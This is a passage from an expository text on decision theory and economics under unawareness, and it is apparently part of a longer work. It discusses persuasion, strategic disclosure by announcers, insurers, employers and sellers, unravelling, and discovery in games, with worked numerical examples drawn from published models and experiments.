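Many people therefore seem to choose explanations by how well they fit the facts. But neither experiment made anyone aware of a new kind of explanation. Barron and Fries's investors knew from the start that the chief executive had changed once, and Aina and Schneider's participants knew what both processes were.

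### How a new explanation differs from a new possibility

The receiver in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory is closer to being unaware. He can judge a story but can't think of one, and he has no prior over stories he hasn't heard. Conditioning on data therefore can't lead him to a new story, just as it couldn't lead Alice to believe in crazy drivers, so somebody or something has to bring the story to mind.

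The investor learns a different way of connecting the success rate to the early failures, but his list of possible states doesn't grow. He always allowed for a success rate of 80%, and his prior for that rate stays the same. Alice, by contrast, gains a new type of driver and has to decide how probable it should have been at the start.

The receiver's fixed prior limits what the persuader can make them believe. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that a persuader who could propose a new prior along with a new model could induce any belief he liked, provided the receiver would entertain both. An open-minded agent reconsiders its prior whenever its awareness grows, so it can't count on the same protection.

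The receiver also treats a new model differently from how an open-minded agent treats a new possibility. Adopting the best-fitting model is equivalent to giving every model one has heard the same prior probability and all other models a probability of zero, then keeping only the most probable model after seeing the data. The equal starting weights are the principle of indifference again. An agent that gave the new model a lower weight and kept both models would be harder to mislead, though it would still have to justify the weight it chose. If the investor gave the persuader's story a prior probability of 10%, its fivefold advantage in fit would raise this to 36%, and his estimate would go from 57% to about 65% instead of 80%.

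Suppose Alice accepts a new hypothesis only if it fits past observations better than her old one. Some invented hypotheses will fail this test. Say she knows of 200 encounters in which somebody refused to yield, and only 4 ended in a crash. She can then dismiss a claim that a fifth of drivers are crazy, because if it were true she would expect about 40 crashes.

A story tailored to the agent's records is harder to guard against. Suppose her old hypothesis is that 2% of drivers are crazy, and her records cover only ten encounters, with one crash, which involved the only red car. A normal driver of a red car now tells her that drivers of red cars always dare. Her records are 50 times as probable under this hypothesis as under her old one, so she adopts it and yields to every red car, including that driver's. If she had instead given the new hypothesis a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, because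 every crash involves a car of some colour, she would put the chance that the next red car has a crazy driver at about 7%, which is below her threshold of 1/10, and she would keep daring.

*Causal Persuasion* (2026) contrasts a naive receiver, who accepts any story consistent with the data shown, with a more demanding one, who accepts that one thing causes another only if the data rule out every alternative. If Alice were the demanding kind, she would reject the story about red cars, since the crash could have been a coincidence. But she can only check alternatives she has thought of, and ten encounters would rarely be enough to rule out every alternative to a true hypothesis either.

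Fit also can't distinguish between hypotheses that have no bearing on past data, such as the mugger's claim to have powers. This claim fits the data exactly as well as the agent's old view, and Schwartzstein and Sunderam's receiver adopts the persuader's view when there is a tie. An agent that requires a strictly better fit will reject the mugger's claim, but it will also ignore an honest warning about a lawsuit that nobody has filed yet.

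For an updateless agent, the test also has to leave out some observations. Alice's old hypothesis gave the dare a probability of zero, so any hypothesis that includes crazy drivers fits the dare better, and the one that fits best is that every driver is crazy. If she chose the hypothesis that fit best, she would set p at 1 and swerve. Because the open-minded rule keeps the dare out of her prior, she can test a new hypothesis only against what she knew at time 0. If she could also use later observations, a counterparty could make a hypothesis pass the test by producing the evidence himself.

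## Announcing some contingencies and not others: the announcer and the insurer

The persuaders in the last section offered new explanations of facts that everyone could see. A better-informed party can also choose which possibilities the other side thinks about. Shopkeepers, insurers and employers do this whenever they choose what to mention before a customer or worker decides. Her natural defence is to ask why they are telling her this, and why now.

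### The announcer's game

*Unawareness and strategic announcements in games with uncertainty* (Ozbay 2007) models a single announcement followed by a single decision. One of several contingencies will occur by chance. The announcer knows all of them and their probabilities, but not which one will occur. The decision maker knows only some of them. Before she acts, the announcer can tell her about any of the contingencies she is missing, or none. She then assigns probabilities to all the contingencies she knows of and picks the act with the highest expected payoff.

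She gives whatever he announces a positive probability and keeps the ratios between her old probabilities the same, as in reverse Bayesianism. These two conditions don't determine how likely she should think the new contingency is, so she has to consider his motives. In what Ozbay calls an awareness equilibrium, each side does the best it can given its own probabilities, and the announcement must be justifiable, which means that, judging by her new probabilities, he could not have done better for himself by announcing less.

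Suppose a shopkeeper earns $20 on a padlock but has to pay the customer $200 if it freezes shut in a hard frost. The customer has never thought about frost. The lock is worth $15 more to her than its price, and a frozen one would cost her $300 even after his payment, so she should buy it only if the probability q that it freezes is below 5%.

The shopkeeper mentions frost. If the customer then leaves without the lock, he earns nothing. If he had kept quiet, she would have bought it, and by her new probabilities he would have expected to earn 20 − 200q dollars. So talking her out of the purchase makes sense for him only if q is at least 10%.

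She might instead settle on a q of 2% and buy the lock anyway. The announcement would then not have changed his earnings, so it would still count as justifiable. Ozbay's refinement excludes this case by having her assume that he spoke to change what she was about to do. Only beliefs with q at 10% or more fit this assumption, so she doesn't buy.

Her inference is sound if the shopkeeper acts on his own interests. If the lock has a 30% chance of freezing, keeping quiet would lose him $40 on average, so he tells her about the risk. If the chance is 1%, he expects to earn $18 by keeping quiet. A scrupulous shopkeeper who mentioned the 1% risk anyway would mislead her, because she would take it to be at least 10% and decide against a lock that was worth buying. In Ozbay's model, an announcer may therefore withhold a contingency so that the decision maker chooses correctly.

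The inference works because mentioning frost loses him a sale. Suppose he also stocks a frost-proof lock on which he earns $50, and mentioning frost will sell it. He then does better by speaking whatever q is, so she can't infer anything from his motive about how likely frost is.

An updateless agent can also reason about an announcer's motives. The open-minded rule keeps the announcement out of the agent's prior, as it kept the dare out of Alice's, but the agent's policy can still prescribe different acts after an announcement and after silence. Suppose half of all padlocks have a 30% chance of freezing and half have a 1% chance, and shopkeepers warn customers only about the first kind. The best policy is then to buy the padlock unless the shopkeeper mentions frost. Alice couldn't use the dare this way because both types of driver dared.

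### Which risks an insurer mentions

Filiz-Ozbay (2012), in *Incorporating unawareness into contract theory*, applies similar reasoning to insurance. The insurer knows every kind of damage that could happen to a customer's property, while the customer knows only some of them and doesn't realise that the insurer knows more. The insurer's contract lists the losses it covers, the payment for each, and the premium. The customer learns of new risks only from the contract, so a homeowner who had never thought about tsunamis might first read about them there. If the contract leaves out a loss, the insurer pays nothing when it happens.

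A clause excluding everything the contract doesn't list would not warn her. If the contract already covers every loss she has thought of, she will conclude that the clause excludes nothing. The insurer could print a probability next to a new risk, but she would have no reason to believe it, since he has no incentive to print the true one.

Filiz-Ozbay applies two tests to what the buyer may believe after reading the contract. Her belief is compatible with the contract if it implies that the insurer doesn't expect to lose money. It is consistent if it implies that no other contract she can now imagine would have been better for him.

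In the main example, the property is worth 1,000 and will suffer damage of either 100, with probability 99%, or 900, with probability 1%. The buyer has thought only of the smaller loss. She dislikes risk, and her utility is the square root of her wealth. If the insurer doesn't mention the larger loss, she pays 100 for cover against a loss of 100 that she considers certain. The insurer pays out 99 on average and earns 1.

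Suppose he offers to cover both losses, and after reading the offer she gives the larger one a probability of 99%. Her expected utility from going uninsured is then 0.01 × √900 + 0.99 × √100 = 10.2, the same as having 104.04 for certain, so she will pay up to 895.96 for the contract. It actually costs the insurer 108 on average, so he earns 787.96.

Her belief passes the first test, because by her reckoning he expects to pay out 892 and earn 3.96. It fails the second, because she can't see why he told her. If he had kept quiet, she would have paid him 100, and she now thinks he would have paid out only 1 on average, for a profit of 99.

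We can use the same numbers to see how much the second test saves her. Let q be the probability she gives the larger loss. If he charges the most she would pay for full cover, she will think that he expects to earn 400q(1 − q) and that silence would have earned him 100q. Telling her makes sense if the first figure is at least as large as the second, which is true for any q up to 75%. At 75% she pays 775, almost seven times what she would pay if she knew the true probability.

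| What happens | Premium | Insurer's true average profit | Certain wealth she would find equally good |
|---|---|---|---|
| She buys no insurance | none | 0 | 888 |
| He covers only the smaller loss | 100 | 1 | 882 |
| He covers both, and she puts the larger at 99% | 896 | 788 | 104 |
| He covers both, and she puts the larger at 75% | 775 | 667 | 225 |
| He covers both, and she puts the larger at 1% | 112 | 4 | 888 |

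The last column uses the true probabilities. Silence harms the buyer a little, because she pays for cover and still has a 1% chance of losing everything. Learning about a real risk can harm her far more if she overestimates it. A closed-minded buyer who went on paying no more than 100 would avoid most of this harm. So would an open-minded buyer who decided that she should have given the larger loss a probability of 1% from the start. But a probability of 75% would also pass both tests, and they don't determine which figure she should choose.

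Pessimism makes the buyer easier to exploit. Filiz-Ozbay finds that if she always adopts the worst belief that passes the first test, a single insurer either tells her nothing new or tells her about one costly loss. If that loss is also unlikely, she will pay far too much to cover it.

The insurer has no reason to mention losses smaller than the ones the buyer already has in mind, since these would only reassure her. If the buyer in the example had thought only of the loss of 900, she would pay 900 to cover it, and the insurer would pay out 9 on average.

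The insurer may also keep quiet about a larger loss. In another of Filiz-Ozbay's examples, a good is worth 10 and will suffer damage of either 8.79 or 9. The buyer is aware only of the smaller loss, but the larger has a probability of 99%. Covering both would hardly raise the premium she is willing to pay. By staying silent, he collects 8.79 and pays out only 1% of the time. The other 99% of the time, she loses 9 and gets nothing back. If he mentioned both losses, she could not hold a belief that both explained his doing so and made the contract worth buying.

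There is always a consistent equilibrium in which the insurer tells the buyer nothing new. Ozbay's game also has an equilibrium without any announcement. The announcer would gain nothing by speaking if the decision maker would give anything he announced so little probability that she acted as before.

The insurer can even profit from a risk he never mentions by adjusting the terms for one the buyer knows about. Filiz-Ozbay has to assume that no payout exceeds the damage. Without this assumption, the insurer in the main example could add 1,000 to both the premium and the payout for the smaller loss. The buyer wouldn't object, because she would be certain of getting the 1,000 back. He would keep it whenever the larger loss occurred, earning another 10 on average.

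### What rival insurers change

Suppose several insurers know about both losses and compete for the same buyer. If they all keep quiet about the larger loss, competition drives the premium for the smaller one down to its true average cost of 99. Any of them can then earn more by mentioning the larger loss.

Once one does, the buyer has to explain why the others charge only 99 to cover a loss of 100 that she had thought was certain. They would lose money unless something else happened at least 1% of the time, so she gives the larger loss at least that probability. She is then willing to pay at least 111.96 for full cover, which costs the insurer 108. The others have to follow, and the premium falls to 108.

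At that price she can also rule out any probability above 1%, because the insurers would lose money if the larger loss were more likely. With rival offers, she can therefore infer the probability from the premium, which she could not do by reasoning about a single insurer's motives.

Filiz-Ozbay proves that competition between insurers always has an equilibrium with full disclosure and a premium equal to the average cost. If some unmentioned loss is at least as bad for the buyer as the risk she already knows about, the insurers will tell her something new in every equilibrium in which they all make the same offer. Without such a loss, they may all stay silent. Filiz-Ozbay still prefers competition to the courts, because to punish concealment a court has to establish that the insurer left the risk out on purpose.

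### An employer who says nothing about effort

The buyer in the insurance example is unaware of a possible chance event, whereas the worker in *Incentives for Unaware Agents* (von Thadden and Zhao, 2012) is unaware of her own options. She works at a certain pace or to a certain standard out of habit, without realising that she could choose another. Her employer can offer a contract that describes the choice and rewards the effort he wants, or one that doesn't mention effort and leaves her to her habits.

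In a simplified version, the worker chooses whether to be careful or careless. She succeeds 80% of the time if she is careful and 40% if she is careless, and each success is worth 300 to the employer. Her utility is the square root of her pay, minus 2 if she is careful, and she will take any job that gives her an expected utility of at least 10.

| Worker | Pay | Average pay | Employer's average profit |
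|---|---|---|---|
| Careful by habit, unaware that she has a choice | 144 | 144 | 96 |
| Careless by habit, unaware that she has a choice | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| Aware that she has a choice | 169 for success, 64 for failure | 148 | 92 |

A worker who knows she can choose how careful to be needs a bonus to stay careful. The bonus makes her pay uncertain, so the employer has to pay her more on average. He therefore says nothing if she is careful by habit, and tells her about the choice if she is careless. Von Thadden and Zhao show more generally that he says nothing when her habitual effort is close enough to the ideal level, and tells her when it is much too low or much too high. Too much effort is a problem for him because her wage has to compensate her for all her work, including work that is worth less to him than he pays for it.

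They don't regard the unaware worker as exploited, since she is unaware only of her own actions. In the simplified version, her expected utility is 10 whether or not she knows she could be careless, provided the employer sets her pay accordingly. If a colleague told her, it would rise to 12 until the employer found out and changed her contract.

Some workers may already know. On a flat wage of 144 they will be careless, and the employer will lose 24 on each of them. If he can offer only one contract, he should give up the flat wage once more than 1 worker in 30 is aware. In von Thadden and Zhao's model he can offer a choice of contracts, and the result is similar. While few workers are aware, he leaves the rest unaware. In most cases there is a point beyond which he does better to tell everybody, so unawareness tends to last only where it is common. Von Thadden and Zhao suggest that the financial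 industry may have passed such a point in the late 1980s and 1990s, when it moved to strongly performance-based pay.

*Delegation and Information Disclosure with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Lei and Zhao, 2021) describes a similar trap for investors. The more an investor is unaware of, the more projects she tends to leave to an expert, which gives the expert a stronger incentive to keep her unaware.

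### How far suspicion protects her

The unaware worker in von Thadden and Zhao's main model doesn't know why her employer offers the contracts he does. The lock buyer and the insurance buyer do consider the other side's motives, but only for what it has told them. Each can compare what the other side gains from its announcement with what it could have gained by saying less, but not with what it could have gained by saying more, because that would involve possibilities she hasn't conceived of.

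Schipper points out that a person may know that there are events she is unaware of, but she can't know that she is unaware of a particular event. So she can't treat silence about that risk as bad news, as a buyer who knew the risk might exist would.

A strange price might still make the buyer suspicious. When every insurer charges 99 to cover a loss of 100 that she considers certain, nothing she is aware of explains the price. Alice thought of crazy drivers when a dare left her in a similar position. Filiz-Ozbay's buyer takes the bargain, although the paper acknowledges that real people might suspect there was something they couldn't name. Even a suspicious buyer might not think of the right contingency. Foo and Schipper (2026), in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness*, point out that players may make up past events when they can't otherwise explain how they reached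 their position.

She could make better use of a vague suspicion by asking for cover against all damage, whatever its cause. An insurer who charges 100 for the loss she knows about would lose money on the wider cover if he charged less than 108. If he refuses, or quotes a higher price, she learns that he may be allowing for something she isn't aware of. She can do this without naming what is missing, but she still won't know what the wider cover is worth, and a monopolist can charge as much as fear makes her willing to pay. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) proposes the more ambitious approach of changing the rules of the transaction so that the parties want to share what they are aware of.

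A higher quote could also be a bluff, but none of the three models allows for this. Ozbay's announcer can choose only from contingencies that might occur. Von Thadden and Zhao's employer either describes the worker's real options or says nothing about them. Filiz-Ozbay states outright that the insurer cannot make up contingencies, so the buyer gives some probability to every risk in the contract.

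The insurance example shows how much this restriction matters. Suppose the damage is always 100 and a loss of 900 is impossible. An honest insurer who charges 100 breaks even. If a dishonest insurer invents the larger loss and the buyer gives it a probability of 75%, she will pay 775 for a contract that costs him 100. He earns 675, slightly more than the 667 he could earn from a real risk, because he never has to pay for the larger loss. The contract still passes both of her tests, since they use only her own beliefs about how likely the loss is.

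A rival could expose him by offering the same cover for 101. She would then know that the larger loss had a probability of no more than 1 in 800, because otherwise the rival would lose money. If there is only one insurer, she has no competing price from which to infer this.

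## Keeping silent: hidden options and undisclosed ratings

An insurer who invents a risk has to mention it, so the buyer can at least ask what he gains by mentioning it. A counterparty who keeps quiet gives her no claim to question, and she can learn from his silence only if she knows what he could have said.

### An option refused and an option never mentioned

Heifetz and colleagues show this with an example in which two people, Anna and Ben, are choosing a concert. Anna prefers Bach and Ben prefers Stravinsky, but each would rather go to the other's favourite together than to their own alone. There is also a Mozart concert, which Ben likes so much that he would go whatever Anna did. In each pair of payoffs, Anna's comes first.

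| | Ben goes to Bach | Ben goes to Stravinsky | Ben goes to Mozart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna goes to Bach | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 4 |
| Anna goes to Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 1, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Anna goes to Mozart | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 6 |

Suppose the Mozart concert is in a distant town and Ben can get there only in Anna's car. If she lends it to him, he will go to Mozart, so she does best to go too and gets 2. If she refuses, Ben concludes that she is going to Bach, because going there with him is the only outcome that gives her more than 2. He goes as well, and she gets 3 while he gets 1. Game theorists call this reasoning forward induction.

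Now suppose the Mozart concert is in town, but Ben has never heard of it and Anna can simply tell him. If she says nothing, he sees an ordinary choice between Bach and Stravinsky. He doesn't know that she has passed up a guaranteed payoff of 2, so he can't infer where she is going, and either concert is a reasonable choice for him. Silence is therefore risky for Anna, and worthwhile only if she thinks the probability that he will choose Bach is above 2/3.

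Ben hasn't thought of a Mozart concert at all, which is different from considering it unlikely. In an example from Heifetz and colleagues, an expert faces a heavy penalty for lying. A decision maker who had merely given the second state probability zero would reconsider it on hearing a surprising recommendation. One who has never conceived of that state, and doesn't think of it even then, assumes the expert has made a mistake that incurs the penalty, and ignores the recommendation.

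Heifetz and colleagues don't let Ben commit in advance, but the payoffs show what would happen if he could and Anna predicted his policy. If he will go to Stravinsky whenever she refuses him the car, she gets at most 1 by refusing, so she lends it and he gets 6 instead of 1. He doesn't know there is a Mozart concert, so he can't plan a response to her silence about it, but he can commit to Stravinsky "unless Anna tells me about something I'd like more". She then gets 1 by staying silent and 2 by telling him, so she tells him.

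An open-minded Ben gets the same result from a plain commitment to Stravinsky, because Anna can foresee that he will switch to Mozart when he hears of it. A closed-minded Ben would go to Stravinsky even if he heard of Mozart, so Anna would gain nothing by telling him, and he would get 3 instead of 6.

### How silence gives sellers away

Economists have argued that sellers can't hide much by keeping quiet. *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) illustrates the argument with restaurants that health inspectors grade from A to F. A restaurant with an A will surely post it in the window, so patrons who see no grade can rule out an A. A restaurant with a B will then post its grade too, rather than let patrons wonder whether it got something worse. The same reasoning applies down the scale, until only restaurants with an F have no reason to post. Economists call this unravelling, and some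 have concluded that firms will disclose many kinds of financial information without a law requiring it.

The argument assumes that a seller can withhold the truth but can't lie about it, and that buyers know he has something to disclose. It also assumes that every seller would rather have buyers know his true quality than take him for the worst. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) mentions a case in which everyone is fully aware, but a buyer gains nothing by proving how much she values a good before the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, because he would then charge her that full amount.

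Real sellers disclose less than the argument predicts. Many restaurants did not post their hygiene grades until they had to, as Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) note in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*. Brown, Camerer and Lovallo (2012) found that film companies tend to withhold their weaker films from critics until release, and that audiences don't fully infer that these films are weaker. Laboratory experiments have also found many cases of incomplete unravelling. One suggested cause, described by Benndorf, Kübler and Normann (2025) in *Information Unraveling and Limited Depth of Reasoning*, is that sellers don't reason enough steps ahead. For example, a restaurant with a D has to realise that those with As, Bs and Cs will all post their grades.

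Hidden grades don't prove that patrons are unaware of grading. Conversely, Halpern and Piermont suggest that someone who seems bad at reasoning about what a seller might have done may not know that the seller could have done it.

### Patrons who have never heard of grades

In an example from Halpern and Piermont, restaurants come in three qualities, and a meal is worth 1, 2 or 3 to the patron depending on the quality. Before he learns anything, the patron gives a restaurant a 1/2 chance of being the lowest quality and a 1/4 chance of being each of the others, so he will pay up to 7/4. The inspectors' grades identify the quality exactly. A patron who has just learned that grades exist may understand this, or may think the two lower grades mean the same thing.

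| True quality | Grade posted, patron reads it correctly | Grade posted, patron merges the lower two | No grade, patron knows about grades | No grade, patron has never heard of grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7/4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4/3 | 1 | 7/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4/3 | 1 | 7/4 |

The table gives the most the patron will pay. If he knows about grades, he assumes the worst when a restaurant doesn't post one, so the unravelling argument holds. If he doesn't know about them, a restaurant of the lowest quality can sell him a meal worth 1 for 7/4 by saying nothing. A restaurant of the highest quality always posts its grade.

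The middle restaurant has to guess how patrons will interpret its grade. Posting the grade raises what they will pay from 7/4 to 2 if they read it correctly, but lowers it to 4/3 if they merge the lower grades. Suppose the restaurant charges everyone the same price and patrons infer nothing from that price. If it posts, it can charge 2 and sell only to those who read the grade correctly, or charge 4/3 and sell to everyone. If it stays silent, it can sell to everyone at 7/4. It therefore posts only if more than 7/8 of its patrons will read the grade correctly. Similarly, a restaurant with a B might hide it from patrons who would think the scale is pass or fail, even though a B is above average.

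This reluctance doesn't necessarily hurt the patron. If the middle restaurant doesn't post its grade, he pays 7/4 for a meal worth 2. Assuming restaurants occur in the proportions he expects and charge as much as he will pay, he loses about 0.31 per meal on average when only the best restaurants post. He loses about 0.38 when the middle ones post too and he reads their grades correctly, because he no longer gets their meals for less than they are worth.

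A law requiring every restaurant to post its grade would bring his average loss to zero, even if he merges the lower grades. He would then pay 1/3 too much at the worst restaurants and 2/3 too little at the middle ones. Because there are twice as many of the worst, his errors would cancel out, and the middle restaurants would bear the cost.

A seller often faces some customers who know what to ask about and others who don't. In a model by Li, Peitz and Zhao, a monopolist becomes less likely to disclose information as the share of unaware consumers grows, since it has no interest in informing them. For example, a food company whose products contain a harmless additive would like to reassure customers who already worry about it, but advertising to everybody may worry customers who had never thought about it. More precise targeting lets it reach the first group without alerting the second. Li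 and colleagues find that better targeting therefore leads to more disclosure, even though it helps the firm keep unaware consumers from learning about the issue.

### Stand-ins for what one may have missed

Halpern and Piermont's patron vaguely suspects that restaurants may know something about themselves that he can't name. The model represents such suspicions with "shadow propositions", placeholders for whatever an agent suspects it has not conceived of. The agent considers some possible worlds that contain only things it can describe and others that also contain one or more placeholders.

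When the agent becomes aware of a new proposition, it discards the worlds with too few placeholders to fit it. It scales up the probabilities of the remaining worlds so that they add up to 1, and replaces a placeholder with the new proposition. If a world has several placeholders, the agent has to decide which one the proposition fits, and it can divide that world's probability among the possible answers. Two patrons can therefore see the same grade and understand it differently, because one matches it to a placeholder that is true of a single quality and the other to a placeholder that is true of two.

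If the agent was certain that it was missing nothing, there are no worlds left to scale up, so Halpern and Piermont's rule doesn't restrict what the agent believes next. This is the usual difficulty with events of probability zero.

Unlike reverse Bayesianism, the rule lets a discovery change the agent's opinion of matters it already understood. In Halpern and Piermont's example, someone who thinks he is probably aware of everything sees another person act strangely and judges her irrational. He then learns a fact he had never thought of. This shows him that he had not fully understood the situation, so he thinks it more likely that she had a good reason.

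Suppose he is 90% sure that he has missed nothing, in which case her behavior makes no sense. If he has missed something, he thinks there is an even chance that she has a good reason. He starts out 5% sure that she is rational. Discovering that he has missed something raises this to 50%, although he has learned nothing about her. Someone whose conduct looks bad can therefore gain by mentioning almost any true fact that the observer had not considered. He can limit this effect by allowing beforehand for missing facts that have nothing to do with her. If such facts account for 8 points of the 10% chance that he has missed something, the discovery makes him only 10% sure that she is rational.

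A patron could also use shadow propositions to interpret silence, but he would then misjudge restaurants that have no rating to hide. Halpern and Piermont assume that the patron's beliefs stay the same when he sees no grade. Suppose a more suspicious patron thinks there is an even chance that restaurants have some kind of rating that the best of them would show him. A restaurant that shows him nothing is then, in his view, less likely to be one of the best, and he will pay about 1.57 instead of 1.75. He would do the same in a town with no inspectors, where the lack of a grade means nothing, and would undervalue every restaurant there.

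Suspicion is better justified in some auctions. In *Raising Bidders' Awareness in Second-Price Auctions* (2024), bidders may be unaware of some characteristic of the object for sale. If the seller has to disclose everything about a characteristic once she mentions it, she keeps bidders unaware of it only when its expected value is negative. Winners who are still unaware therefore pay more, on average, than they would have paid with full awareness. A bidder who can't name any hidden characteristic could still bid slightly less whenever the seller alone decides what to mention. The bidder would have to judge how much less from how earlier purchases turned out.

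A counterparty may also hide good news. Insurers leave out risks that would cost them money to cover, but in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, suppliers may not tell a buyer that costs could be lower than any she has imagined. If she took their silence as a sign of high costs, she would offer them more than she needed to.

### Sellers with more than one thing to disclose

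The standard version of unravelling, which Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published in 1986, assumes an equilibrium in which buyers and sellers correctly anticipate one another's behavior. Heifetz and colleagues reach the same result with a weaker assumption called prudent rationalizability, the subject of their 2021 paper *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-Form Games with Unawareness*. To apply rationalizability, one removes every strategy that isn't a best response to any reasonable belief about the other players, then repeats the process with the strategies that remain. Prudence also requires each player to give some probability to every remaining strategy of the others that fits what she has seen.

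In the restaurant example, the best restaurant is certain to get 3 if it posts its grade. If it stays silent, it can get at most 3, and being prudent, it must allow for patrons who would pay less, so it posts. Patrons can work this out, so they stop believing that a restaurant without a grade might be the best. The middle restaurant then posts for the same reason, and eventually patrons take silence to mean the lowest quality. No one needs to know in advance how the others will behave.

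At every step the patron has to ask which restaurants would have posted their ratings, so he must know that they could post them. Heifetz and colleagues show that unravelling may be incomplete when the seller's information has several dimensions and the buyer is unaware of some of them. A buyer can be properly sceptical about every quality she knows to ask about and still learn nothing about the others. A seller can therefore be frank about price and size without mentioning a defect that the buyer has never imagined.

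### An experiment with a hidden feature

*Disclosure under Unawareness* (Li and Schipper, 2025) tested this prediction in the laboratory. A seller knows the quality of a good and can disclose information about it before a buyer decides how many units to buy. The seller can be vague but can't lie. If the quality is 2, for example, he can say "2" or "2 or 3", but not "3".

According to the *Online Appendix for "Disclosure under Unawareness"* (2025), participants played 15 rounds in which quality was all that mattered. In the 16th round the good also had a feature, either a or b. Feature a is valuable when the quality is 3 and very undesirable when it is 2. The Chinese participants saw these payoffs for the buyer, in yuan:

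| Units bought | Quality 2, feature a | Quality 2, feature b | Quality 3, feature b | Quality 3, feature a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 14 |
| 2 | 16 | 32 | 24 | 22 |
| 3 | 8 | 20 | 36 | 28 |
| 4 | 2 | 14 | 24 | 40 |

In the control treatment, both players learned about the feature and saw the table before the seller chose his message. In the unawareness treatment, only the seller did. He learned from the instructions that the buyer was unaware of the feature and would see the table only if his message mentioned the feature. Otherwise she received a message like those in the earlier rounds, such as "The quality is 2 or 3." He could choose from ten messages, two of which did not mention the feature.

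Suppose an unaware buyer takes two units when she hears "2" and three when she hears "3", which are the right amounts for feature b. A seller with quality 3 and feature a should mention the feature, because the buyer will then take four units instead of three. A seller with quality 2 and feature a should just say "2". He sells two units instead of one, and she earns 16 yuan instead of 28. This wouldn't work in the control treatment, where a sceptical buyer would notice the missing feature, assume the worst and buy one unit.

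Li and Schipper could surprise each participant with the feature only once. After the round, buyers who were still unaware of it read on the screen that the seller could have informed them and had chosen not to. The study used three samples, one in the United States and two in China. For the second Chinese sample, some last-round screens had an added reminder that messages had to include the true quality.

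Overall, as the theory predicts, unravelling occurred in the control treatment but not in the unawareness treatment. However, Li and Schipper found that this was largely because buyers became confused when sellers naively made them aware of the feature. In the theory, unravelling fails because some sellers hide the feature from buyers who can't suspect it.

The experiment is therefore weak evidence that sellers profit from silence. It is better evidence that people handle a possibility badly when they have just heard of it, which is what Halpern and Piermont's middle restaurant fears. It also raises a practical doubt about open-mindedness, since these buyers had trouble using a four-column table that showed exactly what the new possibility was worth.

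### When hidden possibilities come to light

A hidden possibility can also come to light when someone acts on it, as Schipper (2021) shows in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*. In his simplest example, a principal can do a job herself or delegate it to an agent. She has thought of two things the agent might do, and delegating is better for her in either case. But he has a third option that gives him 10 and her nothing. She delegates, he takes the third option, and she discovers it, so the next time she does the job herself.

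Schipper calls a situation like the original one "self-destroying", because rational behavior changes how a player sees it. It becomes self-confirming once rational behavior no longer reveals anything new to the players. He proves that in any finite game with unawareness, some process of rational play and discovery leads to a self-confirming situation. It makes sense to speak of an equilibrium that people could settle into only once the situation is self-confirming.

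People can settle into stable behavior without ever becoming aware of all the options. In another of Schipper's examples, the principal also has an option that the agent has never thought of. If the agent did one of the ordinary things, she could respond in a way that would be best for both of them. He doesn't know this, so he takes his third option instead. Once she discovers that third option, she stops delegating. Since he never does the ordinary thing, he never finds out how she could have responded. Both are worse off as a result. She would gain by telling him, but she has no way to communicate in the game.

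If the agent had irrationally done the ordinary thing in the first round, she would have responded in the way that was best for both, and he would have discovered her option. He would then have had no reason to take his third option, so she would never have found out about it, and both would have been better off.

The earlier examples differ in how long silence can last. If Anna keeps quiet and Ben goes to Bach with her, he will learn nothing there about Mozart, so she can keep quiet again next week. A patron who has a bad meal at a restaurant with no grade learns that the food is bad but not that inspectors grade restaurants. He is more likely to learn about grades from a restaurant of the highest quality, because it gains by posting its own. He can then draw conclusions from other restaurants' silence. Unawareness is therefore less likely to last where at least one seller gains by ending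 it.

Schipper's players care only about the current round, which rules out a patient counterparty who saves a hidden option for later. To see what such a counterparty could do, suppose the principal and the agent work together for ten rounds, with these payoffs in each:

| What happens in a round | Principal | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| She does the job herself | 2 | 0 |
| She delegates and he does ordinary work | 4 | 3 |
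| She delegates and he takes his third option | 0 | 10 |

If he takes the third option in the first round, he gets 10 and she never delegates again. He does better if he behaves for nine rounds and takes it in the last, which gives him 37 in total. She gets 36 and discovers the option too late to respond.

Yet she would be worse off if somebody told her about the third option at the start and she then did whatever looked best in each round. She wouldn't delegate in the tenth round, so he would have no reason to behave in the ninth. She could foresee that, so she wouldn't delegate in the ninth either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. She would do the job herself all ten times and get 20.

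An updateless principal doesn't have this problem if the agent can predict her policy. If she is open-minded, she can adopt the policy of delegating in every round until he takes the third option when she hears of it. He will then wait until the tenth round to take it, and she will get 36, the same as if nobody had told her. But she has to delegate in the tenth round even though she knows he will take the third option, for the same reason that she would pay the predictor after the coin had landed heads.

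If the principal is closed-minded and her old policy was simply to delegate, she keeps delegating even after the agent has taken the third option. He then has no reason to hide it or save it for later, so he takes it in all ten rounds and she gets nothing. In Chicken, the normal driver dares because Alice is willing to reconsider, but here a principal's willingness to reconsider keeps the agent from taking the third option for nine rounds, because he knows she would stop delegating if he took it.

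## A buyer who does not know which costs are possible

The principal in the last example was unaware of something the agent could do. A buyer can also be unaware of what a job might cost. Her policy is a menu of contracts, which she designs for the kinds of contractor she can imagine. A contractor who knows of another kind can decide whether to tell her about it before she writes the menu. In *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, Alejandro Francetich and Burkhard Schipper work out which contractors would want her to change the menu.

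### Why a cheap contractor earns more than his costs

Suppose a homeowner wants a garden wall. With all amounts in hundreds of dollars, a wall of q metres is worth 20q − q² to her, so each extra metre is worth less than the one before. A contractor's cost is 2 per metre if his crew is quick and 4 if it is slow. Only he knows which it is, and she thinks the two are equally likely.

If she could see his costs, she would have a quick contractor build 9 metres for 18 and a slow one build 8 metres for 32, paying each exactly what the work costs him. But if she offered both contracts without knowing his costs, a quick contractor would pretend to be slow, build 8 metres at a cost of 16, and keep the other 16 of the 32 she paid. To make him choose the 9 metres, she has to leave him as much profit as he could make by pretending. Economists call this profit an information rent. Screening is their term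 for designing a menu of contracts so that each type of contractor picks the one meant for him.

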